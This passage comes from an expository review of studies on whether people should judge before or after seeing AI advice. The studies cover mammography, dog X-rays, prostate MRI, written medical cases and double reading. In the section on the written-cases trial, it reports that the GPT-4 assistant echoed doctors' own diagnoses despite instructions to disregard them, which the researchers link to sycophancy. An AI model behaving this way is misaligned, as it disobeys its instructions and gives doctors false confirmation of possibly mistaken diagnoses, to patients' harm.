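Still, there are signs that the AI had a strong influence when radiologists saw its score first. Barinov and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the cases in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement between pairs of radiologists was 0.42 to 0.55 without AI, 0.56 to 0.66 when they saw the AI's score after their first rating, and 0.62 to 0.75 when they saw it from the start. When each radiologist rated the 50 control lesions again without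 AI, agreement with their own earlier ratings was 0.53 to 0.60. So radiologists who saw the AI's score from the start agreed with each other more than radiologists working without AI agreed with their own earlier ratings.

Barinov and colleagues note that earlier studies, mostly of detection, found little difference between the two orders. Their explanation is that in a search, the radiologist and the software both add spots to a shared list, so it doesn't much matter whose come first. In a diagnosis, both answer the same question, so a radiologist who has already answered must concede a mistake to accept a different answer from the AI. If this is right, the ultrasound result is a better guide than CT colonography to what would happen with a police risk score, since the officer and the software also answer the same question.

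### The Nottingham mammography study

Second-reader mode can show what a radiologist adds after seeing the marks, but it can't show which findings the radiologist would have overlooked if the AI's output had been there from the start. A crossover study can. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study what happens when the AI is wrong. Ten readers from England's breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious areas and scored them from 0 to 100.

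The researchers deliberately included many of the AI's errors. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, which is 10 of the 14 cancers compared with five or six.

When reading with AI, these readers missed most of the cancers that the AI missed. They had found many of those cancers without AI six weeks before, so difficulty in seeing them does not explain those misses. The AI-assisted readings alone could not have ruled out that explanation.

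Less expectedly, the readers raised fewer false alarms themselves in the 14 healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged. The readers' median specificity for these women rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such mammogram. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when they worked alone, but only two did when the AI marked three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Perhaps the readers took such low scores as reassurance.

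The readers may also have become more reluctant to call women back by the second round, which would explain why they found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Everyone read without AI first and, as in the pathology experiment, no group worked unaided in both rounds, so the effect of the AI can't be separated from the effect of the second round.

The eye-tracking results are some evidence against a general change in the second round. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib says the readers' visual search changed only when the AI was wrong. In the cases with missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with AI and 0.47 without. Taib interprets this as less effort spent searching. But a 6% drop in the fixation rate seems too small to explain why detection fell by almost half, so readers may also have looked at some of the cancers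 and dismissed them.

A narrower search isn't always harmful. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and that their accuracy improved. Although searching this way can save effort when the AI marks the right area, it can lead radiologists to miss a cancer when the AI doesn't.

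The study also leaves open whether the readers were wrong to trust the AI. Suppose seven of 1,000 women in ordinary screening have cancer, and an AI catches six of the cancers and clears 900 women. Only one of those 900 has cancer, so it makes sense for a reader to be a little less vigilant with them. In the Nottingham test set, the AI's result was negative in 20 cases, and 14 of those women had cancer, so the same trust was badly misplaced. According to Hall, the readers also had little experience with AI, so they may not have known how far to trust it in either setting.

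A first read with no deletions would have kept the 10 cancers that the typical reader found alone. It would also have kept that reader's false alarms in 11 of the 14 healthy women whom the AI flagged.

### Double reading in Dutch and English breast screening

These experiments used old images, and the FDA warns that radiologists may read differently when no patient's care depends on the answer. Breast screening programs provide evidence from real decisions, although the advice comes from people, not algorithms. In many European programs, two readers examine every mammogram. The second reader can't see the first reader's decision in *blinded double reading*, but can in non-blinded reading.

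Klompenhouwer and colleagues compared blinded and non-blinded reading in the south of the Netherlands, alternating monthly over 87,487 mammograms. If either radiologist wanted to recall a woman for further tests, the program referred her. Blinded reading led to more recalls and more false positives (women recalled who turned out not to have cancer). It also found 7.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.5, but that difference could be chance. The evidence was stronger for a difference in the program's sensitivity, which also counts cancers that came to light before the next screening. Sensitivity was 83% with blinded reading and 76% without. Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues, in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred*, found that blinded reading also led to more biopsies.

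In England, by contrast, screening centers recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader worked blind, and found about the same number of cancers. This result comes from *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), which analyzed 1.1 million screenings at centers that use arbitration, in which a third reader or a group settles disagreements.

| What the reader could see | Recalled | False positives | Cancers found per 1,000 |
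|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, first reader's decision hidden | 3.3% | 2.6% | 7.4 |
| Netherlands, first reader's decision shown | 2.8% | 2.2% | 6.5 |
| England, first reader's decision hidden | 4.0% | 3.1% | 8.8 |
| England, first reader's decision shown | 4.2% | 3.3% | 8.6 |

The way each program handles disagreements probably explains much of the contrast. Blinded readers disagree more often. In the Dutch program every disagreement led to a recall, so more disagreement meant more recalls. In England a disagreement goes to arbitration, which clears some of the women. A second reader who follows the first reader's recall can prevent that arbitration.

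Cooper and colleagues found signs that seeing the first reader's decision influences the second reader. Among women attending for the first time whom the first reader wanted to recall, the second reader agreed in an estimated 75% of cases when they could see that decision and 70% when they couldn't. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women whether or not they could see the decision. This is hard to reconcile with the Dutch results. There, a woman whom the first reader recalled was referred whatever the second reader thought, so the extra recalls under blinded reading must have come from women whom the first reader had cleared, unless the first readers also behaved differently.

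The English comparison is weaker because most centers always used one method, and centers using different methods may have differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues checked this by looking at the first readers, who decide before the second reader does and so can't be influenced by that decision. The first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader worked blind (5.1% compared with 5.4%), so blinding can't be the whole explanation.

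Radiologists who are blinded to each other's decisions may still share a source of influence. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) examines 99,013 Dutch screenings. First readers found 616 cancers, and blinded second readers added 82 more, along with 530 false positives. Neither radiologist saw the other's decision, but both could see the opinion of the technologist who had taken the mammogram.

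### Hiding the technologists' warnings

Geertse, Setz-Pels and colleagues, in *Added Value of Prereading Screening Mammograms for Breast Cancer by Radiologic Technologists*, tested the effect of those opinions. Dutch technologists check each mammogram after taking it and can attach a warning, which the radiologist normally sees and hears on opening the examination. From September 2017 to May 2019, the screening program showed the warnings in some months and hid them in others. Every six weeks, a supervising radiologist reviewed the cases in which a technologist had given a warning but the radiologists had not recalled the woman. These are the results for 109,596 women, including the recalls from the reviews:

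| | Warnings hidden | Warnings shown |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

*From training to audit* (Geertse, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, reports counts that show more directly how much the warnings influenced the radiologists. Before the reviews, radiologists recalled 439 of the 1,339 women with a hidden warning (33%) and 627 of the 1,408 with a visible one (45%). The technologists gave warnings at the same rate in both periods, so seeing the warning apparently raised the chance of a recall by about 12 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the months with visible warnings might have credited the technologists with all 627 recalls, although the radiologists would have recalled most of these women anyway.

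Radiologists didn't seem reassured when a mammogram had no warning. Among women whose mammograms had none, they recalled 1.25% when warnings were hidden and 1.35% when warnings were visible, a difference that could be due to chance. This differs from the Nottingham result, perhaps because about 97% of Dutch mammograms have no warning, so radiologists learn little from its absence.

Most of the extra recalls were false alarms. Before the reviews, visible warnings were associated with 3.9 more recalls per 1,000 women but only 0.2 more detected cancers. Allowing for sampling error, the true difference in cancers could be as high as about 1.1 per 1,000, but even then most of the extra recalls would be false alarms.

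But the warnings contained useful information. When the supervising radiologists reviewed the 900 hidden warnings that had not led to a recall, they recalled 51 of the women, and 19 of those (37%) had cancer, a higher rate than among the radiologists' own recalls. Nine of the 19 had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that hasn't spread beyond the milk ducts. Only two supervisors made these decisions, and they may have been more selective than their colleagues, so the later timing may not fully explain the higher rate. The study also didn't follow up on cancers that appeared between screenings. Geertse proposes hiding the warnings during the radiologist's own reading and showing them immediately afterward, while the radiologist can still change the decision.

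## Do people follow an AI less when they judge first?

Geertse's proposal works only if a radiologist who has just made a decision will still listen to a warning. Several experiments have directly compared judging before seeing the AI's advice with judging after. On the whole, people who judged first followed the AI slightly less. They resisted some wrong advice, but they also ignored a good deal of correct advice.

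### Red triangles on dog X-rays

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports the most detailed comparison, with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and answered yes or no to 33 possible findings per dog. An AI gave every finding a confidence score and put a red triangle beside those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and triangles from the start. The other eight answered first, clicked a button to reveal the AI's output, and could then revise their answers.

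The AI-first group's final answers matched the AI's 91% of the time, compared with 89% for the judge-first group. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but both percentages mean very little by themselves. The AI flagged only 11% of findings, so a radiologist who left every answer at the default "no" without looking at the images would also have matched it 89% of the time.

When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first group marked it as present 71% of the time and the judge-first group 65%. When the AI showed no flag, the AI-first group marked the finding as present 7% of the time and the judge-first group 8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

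The best evidence of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60% cutoff. A finding with a score of 61% is barely more likely to be real than one with 59%, and the radiologists could see the scores, so the triangle added almost no information. A sharp rise in "yes" answers at the cutoff would suggest that they were responding to the triangle itself. Fogliato and colleagues estimated a rise of 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and 11 in the judge-first group.

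Most of the 11-point rise in the judge-first group probably has a cause other than anchoring. After seeing the AI's output, that group added only 47 of the roughly 1,160 flagged findings, or 4%. Unless those 47 were concentrated just above the cutoff, they can't account for the rise, and most of it must have been there before anyone in the group saw a triangle. Perhaps the findings above the cutoff were easier to see in a way that the fitted curve missed. In that case, the triangle's effect on the AI-first group was closer to about 13 points, the difference between the groups.

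The effect was also much weaker for findings that need urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, the AI-first group marked it present 67% of the time and the judge-first group 65%. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers suggest that radiologists put more effort into the urgent findings. However, they chose this split after seeing the main results, so the test needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

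The experiment was small, and five of the 24 radiologists the company selected didn't complete it. The researchers had estimated only a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement, and they set a lenient threshold for significance (p below 0.1). The radiologists worked from one image per dog without clinical history, and knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

### Seventy revisions in 10,560 answers

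The eight judge-first radiologists gave 10,560 answers in total and changed 70, 65 of them to the AI's answer. Their switch rate was about 5%.

Reviewers can hold firm without considering the advice at all, so this result isn't necessarily good news for someone who wants independent reviewers. A reviewer who does consider the advice should switch more often when the AI is more likely to be right, and here the AI was usually right. After the revisions, the group still disagreed with the AI on about 11% of findings. The AI was right on 94% of all findings and the group on 90%. Because the answers were yes or no, exactly one side was right in each disagreement, so the 11% must consist of about 7.5% where the AI was right and 3.5% where the radiologists were. The radiologists overruled the AI in 95% of their initial disagreements, and the AI was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements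 that remained.

Other details point to attachment, or at least to a lack of interest. The radiologists often spent very little time on the AI's output, and Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that they were more willing to revise when a finding was urgent or hard to interpret. The judge-first group was also less inclined to ask for help. When radiologists saw something the AI hadn't flagged, those in the judge-first group said they would want a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the AI-first group. For urgent findings, the figures were 9% and 22%. These rates varied greatly from one radiologist to another, but they suggest that disagreeing with the AI was more likely to raise doubts in someone who hadn't yet answered.

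This had a downside in the AI-first group. When the radiologist and the AI both saw a finding, radiologists in that group wanted a second opinion only 1% of the time, compared with 3% in the judge-first group. Agreement with the AI seems to have reassured them, whether or not that was justified.

Reasons other than attachment may also explain why there were only 70 revisions. Reopening a finished case is tedious, especially one with 33 answers, and the researchers compare it to the mental strain of being interrupted. The radiologists may also have had good reason to distrust the reference standard that makes the AI look so accurate. A finding counted as present if at least half of 10 to 13 earlier radiologists had reported it, and the researchers had deliberately chosen images on which those radiologists disagreed. Someone who correctly spotted a faint abnormality that most of them had missed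 would get no credit. Both groups marked 14% of findings as present, twice the share in the reference standard, and some of those extra findings may have been real.

The radiologists' own impressions are consistent with the judge-first group seeing the AI's output as an afterthought. That group called it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group. On a seven-point scale, the judge-first group rated it 2.5 for speeding up their work and the AI-first group rated it 4.2, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

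### Judging first when the advice is wrong

Fogliato and colleagues also compared radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They made this comparison for the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, where the reference standard is most trustworthy.

| | AI-first | Judge-first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

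Both differences could be due to chance, but they go in the directions one would expect if the AI-first group was following the AI more. Suppose the AI is wrong on 50 findings out of 1,000. At these rates, judging first would prevent two errors among those 50 (4%) and add 19 among the other 950 (2%). It would reduce the total number of errors only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time.

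That calculation treats all errors alike. When the AI was right, the AI-first group did better because it raised fewer false alarms (4% compared with 6%), but it missed slightly more real findings (11% compared with 8%). A clinic that worried mainly about missed disease might therefore prefer the judge-first order even at a much lower AI error rate.

Researchers often create wrong advice in order to study it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment of this kind led by Pesapane, the radiologist who tells trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's output. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with it, and then with AI plus heatmaps showing which areas had influenced its recommendation, with at least a month between sessions. The AI's recommendations resembled BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram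 looks. In 30% of cases the researchers secretly moved the recommendation by one category, which made it wrong but believable.

Six radiologists each read 60 altered cases, for a total of 360 readings. In half of the readings, the AI's recommendation came first, and the radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 (36%). In the other half, they judged first, and they switched from a correct answer to the altered advice in 61 of 180 (34%).

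So Pesapane's own experiment gives his advice to trainees little support but doesn't refute it, and the researchers still think a safer workflow may need an unaided read. Even if we treat every reading as independent, which overstates the precision of a study with six readers, the true effect of judging first could be anything from a 12-point reduction to an 8-point increase. The two percentages also measure slightly different things. A radiologist who would have chosen the wrong category anyway can count as a follower in the AI-first order, but not in the judge-first order, where they have no correct answer to give up. Correcting for that would shrink the difference further.

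The heatmaps seemed to matter much more than the order. With them, the rates fell to 18% and 17%. But the heatmap session always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same mammograms for the third time and had already had one session to notice that the AI made mistakes, so some of the improvement may be due to experience. The altered cases also can't show whether the radiologists had become better at judging the AI or just more skeptical of everything it recommended.

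Gommers and colleagues (2026) compared AI marks shown at once with marks shown on request. Nine Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms, and the display mode made no difference. This is limited evidence about judging first, because neither mode included an unaided read. Both showed the AI's overall category for the examination from the start. A radiologist who knows that the AI rated a mammogram as suspicious already has the most important part of its advice and lacks only the location.

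Experiments with members of the public have also had mixed results. In the two experiments by Agudo and colleagues, participants judged defendants in a series of criminal cases and saw support from a supposed AI either before or after making their own judgment. Incorrect support made them less accurate, especially when it came first. This is the clearest evidence in favor of Agudo's recommendation for VioGén.

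Fogliato and colleagues summarize three other experiments. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice if they had to answer before seeing it. Green and Chen (2019) had people make predictions about defendants and loan applicants, and found that predicting before seeing the algorithm's advice improved accuracy only marginally. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in an earlier experiment with a similar setup, detected neither anchoring nor any difference in accuracy between judging first and seeing the advice first.

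Buçinca and colleagues use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for design features meant to make people think before they accept a machine's answer, such as requiring them to answer first or making them wait for the advice. According to Fogliato and colleagues, people trusted an AI less and were less willing to work with it when it came with such features. The veterinary radiologists who judged first also seemed less willing to use the AI in their daily work. They rated their willingness at 3.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.2 for the AI-first group, although the difference could be chance.

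### Judging first when the advice is right

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, asked eight radiologists to decide whether prostate MRI scans showed significant cancer. They first read 75 cases, judging each one before seeing the AI's answer. At least 30 days later they read 100 cases, including 50 repeats, with the AI's answer shown first. Biopsies or surgery had established the right answer for every case, a firmer standard than a vote among radiologists.

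In the judge-first session, the average radiologist initially disagreed with the AI on 22.6 of the 75 cases and switched on 4.6 of them, a switch rate of 20%. The reported accuracy figures make it possible to estimate which ones:

| Average per radiologist | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial disagreements | 13.6 | 9.0 |
| Switched to the AI's answer | about 3.4 | about 1.2 |
| Kept the first answer | about 10.2 | about 7.8 |

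In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, that is a relative AI reliance of about 0.25 and a relative self-reliance of about 0.87. The radiologists rejected nearly nine-tenths of the wrong advice, but they also rejected about three-quarters of the right advice. The two ratios add up to 1.12, only a little above the 1 expected from switching at random.

On the 50 repeated cases, the radiologists were right 65.7% of the time when they judged first and 64.7% when they saw the AI's answer first. The AI alone scored 70%. Final agreement with the AI was higher in the AI-first session, at 78.4% compared with 75.5%, but these figures cover all 75 cases in one session and all 100 in the other, and the AI was more accurate on the larger set. Even radiologists who ignored the AI might have agreed with it more often on that set.

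The sessions differed in feedback as well as order. Before the AI-first session, Chen and colleagues showed each radiologist how accurate they had been alone, how accurate the AI had been, and how many of their switches had been correct. The radiologists had to answer a question about these figures before continuing. The feedback was worth testing, but its effect can't be separated from that of the order. Most of the radiologists learned that the AI had outperformed them, so one would expect the feedback, like the change in order, to make them follow it more. The small increase in agreement suggests that neither had much effect, unless some radiologists responded to their mistaken switches by following the AI less.

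Doctors working on written cases were more willing to revise. For *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues recruited 70 US doctors in December 2024 and January 2025, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six descriptions of real patients. For every patient, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two other doctors graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

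The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4 with special instructions. Newer models have since overtaken it. It produced its own diagnoses and next steps, then compared them with the doctor's and criticized each one. The 27 doctors in the AI-first group could use it from the start. The 43 doctors in the judge-first group answered with the help of ordinary references such as PubMed, then pasted their answers into the AI and either revised or kept them.

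The judge-first group scored 75% before seeing the AI's response and 82% afterward. The AI-first group scored 85%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's care, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory, and this was one of several comparisons, so the true advantage may well be smaller.

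The doctors who judged first did revise their answers. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Fourteen of them gave the AI only the required input, and all 14 still changed something. They had much more reason to reconsider than the veterinary radiologists did. The AI responded to each of their diagnoses with objections and evidence, which are harder to ignore than a red triangle. The doctors also had to decide explicitly whether to revise or keep their answers.

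Several problems make the trial a weak test of whether the order matters. The researchers randomized whole sessions of up to five doctors rather than individuals, which left the groups uneven. Six doctors, all in the judge-first group, didn't always follow the procedure. Some pasted in the patient's description without their own answers. In a tenth of the judge-first cases, the AI didn't show the intended comparison of its views with the doctor's. These failures may have held back the judge-first group, though probably not by much.

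### When the AI has seen the reviewer's answer

A more serious problem in the trial was that the AI sometimes anchored on the doctors' answers. The judge-first doctors gave it their answers together with the patient's description, and it didn't always disregard them in its own analysis, despite instructions to do so.

Everett and colleagues randomly sampled 58 cases, 29 judge-first and 29 AI-first, and checked how often the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. It did in 48% of judge-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. For next steps, the lists overlapped completely in 52% of judge-first cases and 24% of AI-first cases. The researchers link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which training can encourage when it rewards answers that people like.

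Taken at face value, the 3% is also surprisingly low. Doctors in the AI-first group had just read the AI's five diagnoses. If they had been copying from that list, all three of their own diagnoses should have appeared on it far more often than once in 29 cases. So the AI may have anchored on the doctors more than they anchored on it.

Randomizing the order isolates anchoring only if both groups receive the same advice, and here they didn't. The judge-first doctors got advice that partly repeated their own ideas, so it gave them less new information. This could explain some of the AI-first group's advantage even if the doctors weren't anchored to their first judgments. The repetition could also do harm, because a doctor with a mistaken diagnosis would see it confirmed by what looked like a second opinion.

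The weight of advice also becomes misleading when the software's rating is influenced by the reviewer's. Suppose a reviewer rates a risk at 40, and the software would have rated it at 70 independently but gives 55 after receiving the reviewer's answer. If the reviewer then moves to 50, the formula gives 10/15, or 0.67. Measured against the software's independent rating, the same movement is 10/30, or 0.33. An auditor using the first figure would conclude that the reviewer had moved most of the way toward the software's rating, even though that rating had already shifted halfway toward the reviewer's.

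A simple remedy is to have the software finish its analysis before it receives the reviewer's answer, and to hide the result until the reviewer has committed. The software that read the prostate scans and X-rays worked only from images, so the reviewer's answer couldn't influence it. But the answer can influence a chatbot that processes the whole conversation, or any other system that takes the answer as an input.

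### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once we account for how good the AI was. The table gives the final results in each order for the three experiments above with professionals and for Barinov and colleagues' breast ultrasound study. The measures differ, so results can only be compared within a row.

| Task | AI alone | AI-first | Judge-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog X-rays (accuracy) | 94% | 91% | 90% |
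| Prostate scans, repeated cases (accuracy) | 70% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Written medical cases (average score) | 87% | 85% | 82% |
| Breast ultrasound (average AUC) | 0.865 | 0.817 | 0.782 |

The AI alone did best in every row. When that is true and people can't tell which of its answers are wrong, anything that makes them follow it more tends to raise their accuracy. People did better with the AI-first order in three of the four rows, and in Cabitza and colleagues' studies of electrocardiograms and knee scans. Agudo and colleagues and Buçinca and colleagues reported findings in favor of judging first, but those findings concern what people did when the advice was wrong. The results are compatible because following an AI less makes people more accurate when it is wrong and less accurate when it is right.

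The prostate scans are a weak exception. They show that judging first doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but the difference there amounts to only half a case per radiologist.

Higher accuracy is not enough reason for an agency to choose an order, because by that criterion every row of the table favors removing the reviewer. An agency that keeps a reviewer to catch the AI's errors needs to know how many errors the reviewer catches in each order and how much correct advice the reviewer rejects. Most of these experiments report only the combined result. The dog X-ray data are the main exception, but the estimates are too rough to show which order is better.

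Judging first may help more when several reviewers examine the same case. Chen and colleagues combined the eight radiologists' final answers by majority vote. In the judge-first session, the vote was right in 73.3% of the 75 cases and the AI in 69.3%. In the AI-first session, the vote was right in 75% of the 100 cases and the AI in 76%. A vote cancels errors that reviewers don't share, and reviewers who all start from the same AI output probably share more errors. Consistent with this, radiologists in the other studies agreed with one another more when they saw the AI's output first. Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.55 for the AI-first veterinary radiologists and 0.49 for the judge-first group. Barinov and colleagues' radiologists also agreed more when the AI's score came first.

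This is suggestive at best, because the two votes covered different cases, the feedback came only before the AI-first session, and the judge-first panel's lead over the AI was just three cases out of 75. It is worth testing properly, since panels and second readers are already common in medicine.

Experience seems to affect how much people follow an AI in general. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists depended less on theirs. In the experiment with altered mammograms, the least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice from the AI in 42% of readings when they saw it first, and the most experienced did so in 30%. Judging first did not noticeably help either group, as the rates fell only to 38% and 28%, a difference of two readings out of 60 for the least experienced and one for the most experienced.

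The source of an opinion can matter as well as its timing. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists served as second readers of mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already assessed. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. None of the four judged a mammogram before seeing the earlier opinion, so the study can't show whether doing so would have changed the result. But it is evidence against assuming that people who see a machine's answer first will accept it uncritically.

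Fogliato and colleagues hope to keep radiologists as engaged as the AI-first group while making them more resistant to errors. They suggest showing the AI's output from the start but asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with it on an urgent finding and the AI's confidence is very high. Another option is to require a second radiologist's opinion in such cases. Either might make people think harder before overruling an AI that is usually right. But both add work only when the reviewer disagrees, so a tired reviewer could avoid the work by agreeing. Also asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements would reduce that temptation.

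## Does recording a first judgment change the judgment being measured?

Measuring people's attitudes or behavior can change them, an effect psychologists call measurement reactivity. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *A Holistic Bayesian Approach to Addressing Measurement Reactivity*, give an example from suicide prevention research. Harel and colleagues measured attitudes toward suicide before and after a program, and scores rose even in the control group, apparently because answering the first questionnaire had taught people something.

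A reviewer's first judgment may differ from what the reviewer would have decided without any software, because the reviewer expects advice or has already picked up hints of it. Even if the first judgment is sincere, stating it may change how the reviewer responds to the advice.

### Placeholder answers

A reviewer who knows that a score is coming has little reason to work hard on a first judgment they can change a minute later. Suppose an officer would rate a man's danger at 60 after reading his whole file without seeing the software's score. Instead, she skims the file, enters 40, and reads it properly only after seeing the software's score of 80. She then settles on 70. Her recorded WOA is 30/40, or 0.75, but measured from 60 it would be 10/20, or 0.5, so an auditor using the recorded figure would overestimate how much she deferred to the software.

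Psychologists tested whether expecting advice matters in five preregistered experiments with about 2,000 participants in total. They suspected that people who expect advice make a rough first guess and stay open to changing it, while people who think their answer is final tend to defend it. Participants estimated quantities such as a product's carbon footprint or the number of objects in a photograph, then saw what they believed was another person's estimate and could revise their own. The last two columns show how much more weight people gave to advice they had expected. (The effect size, d, is the difference in standard deviations, and 0.2 is conventionally small.)

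| Participants | When the advice came | What they expected | Difference in WOA (95% interval) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | After all the first estimates | Advice, or no advice | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.04) | −0.03 |
| 292 | After all the first estimates | Advice, or an unspecified second part | −0.02 (−0.06 to 0.03) | −0.04 |
| 119 | After each first estimate | An 80% or 20% chance of advice | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.12 |
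| 297 | After each first estimate | An 80% or 20% chance of advice | 0.02 (0.01 to 0.04) | 0.09 |
| 1,111 | After all the first estimates | An 80% or 20% chance of advice | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) | 0.01 |

Expecting advice had a clear effect only when the advice followed each estimate, which is how a judge-first workflow normally runs. Even then the effect was small. Someone who gave unexpected advice a weight of 0.30 would give expected advice about 0.32 to 0.35. The first estimates didn't differ consistently, and expecting advice didn't change the improvement in people's accuracy in any experiment. The design also can't separate the effect of expecting advice from that of expecting a chance to revise.

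These results are reassuring, but they come from volunteers who could win something for accurate estimates. An officer at the end of a shift earns nothing for a careful first rating, so placeholder ratings may be much more common in police stations than in experiments.

The experiment with 200 participants also produced an accidental example of reactivity. Between the first and final estimates, about half of the participants filled in a short questionnaire about their feelings. Among participants who hadn't expected advice, those who filled it in gave the advice 0.13 more weight than those who didn't. That is more than twice the largest effect of expectation in the table. The researchers had meant the questionnaire to measure people's discomfort at reopening a settled answer, but they suspect it relieved the discomfort instead.

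Paying people for a correct first answer is one way to discourage placeholders. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people answered law school admission questions and estimated quantities with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could earn one bonus for being right before seeing the advice and another for being right after. The researchers argue that people have less incentive to engage with a question when the advice comes with it, so experiments that present the two together can make over-reliance look artificially high. But if officials see the software's rating from the start at work and engage less as a result, their over-reliance is real.

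Withholding the advice in a random fraction of cases, as the FDA recommends, also discourages placeholders. But in the two experiments where advice followed each estimate, people gave it slightly less weight when they had thought they were unlikely to receive it. A test that often withholds the advice might therefore slightly understate its influence in daily work, where it always appears. The effect is small enough that this seems acceptable in exchange for more careful first answers.

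### When the software's opinion leaks out early

A reviewer may also learn the software's rating before it is shown. If the software puts the most suspicious scans at the top of a hospital's worklist, a radiologist who opens the first scan already has a good idea of its score. The same is true of an officer in a specialist unit that receives only cases the software rates as dangerous.

Leakage usually makes the WOA too low. Suppose an officer would have rated a case at 40, but its place in the queue leads her to write 50. She then sees the software's score of 80 and settles on 60. Her recorded WOA is 10/30, or 0.33, but the software moved her 20 of the 40 points between her unprompted rating and its score, which is a WOA of 0.50. In yes-or-no decisions, an officer who follows such a hint appears to have agreed with the software independently.

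Fogliato and colleagues guarded against this by shuffling the images in each series separately for every veterinary radiologist. A more persistent problem is that eight of the 19 radiologists had labeled X-rays to train AI. They may have learned some of the same conventions as the software and so agreed with it more often before seeing its output.

Shuffling also can't stop people from learning as they go. Advice on earlier cases can improve a person's first judgments on later ones, even if nobody tells them how accurate the advisor is. That helps the decisions, but after a few months with the software, an officer's first ratings no longer show how she would do had she never used it. To measure that, an agency would need a comparison group that never sees the scores.

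### Holding an opinion and stating it

Stating a first judgment might make a reviewer less willing to listen to advice, even if the judgment is careful and free of hints. The experiments in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) help to separate the effect of stating an opinion from that of merely having one.

In one study, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods. Half of the students knew what each food was, wrote down an estimate, and then saw five other people's estimates before giving a final answer. The other half saw a letter instead of the food's name, along with six estimates from people who had known the name. The students who didn't know the foods' names had an average error of 66 calories, compared with 76 for those who did.

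The students who knew the food kept their first answer 52.5% of the time. Averaging all six estimates would have reduced their error to about 55. Instead, they did about as well as the average of two randomly chosen estimates, so they wasted most of the information they had.

Writing down a first estimate doesn't seem to have caused the gap in error. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tested this with 89 new participants who gave no first estimate, and the gap was almost identical (66.1 compared with 76.0). People who recognize a food apparently form an opinion whether or not anyone asks for it, and then favor the estimates close to it. If reviewers do the same, recording a first judgment should do little harm, because they would have formed it anyway. But people can make equal errors while using advice differently, and the figures for people who did and didn't write an estimate come from separate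 experiments.

In another experiment, with 92 participants, the blindfolded group gave an estimate based on five other people's answers and only then learned the name of the food. They changed their estimates in about 80% of cases, but their error stayed at 66, compared with 78 for people who knew the name from the start. Despite this result, showing an officer the score before the case file would be risky, because five people's errors partly cancel out and a single faulty score has no other estimates to offset it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel also note that suspending judgment matters less when the person deciding knows more than the advisors do.

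### Pushing away from good advice

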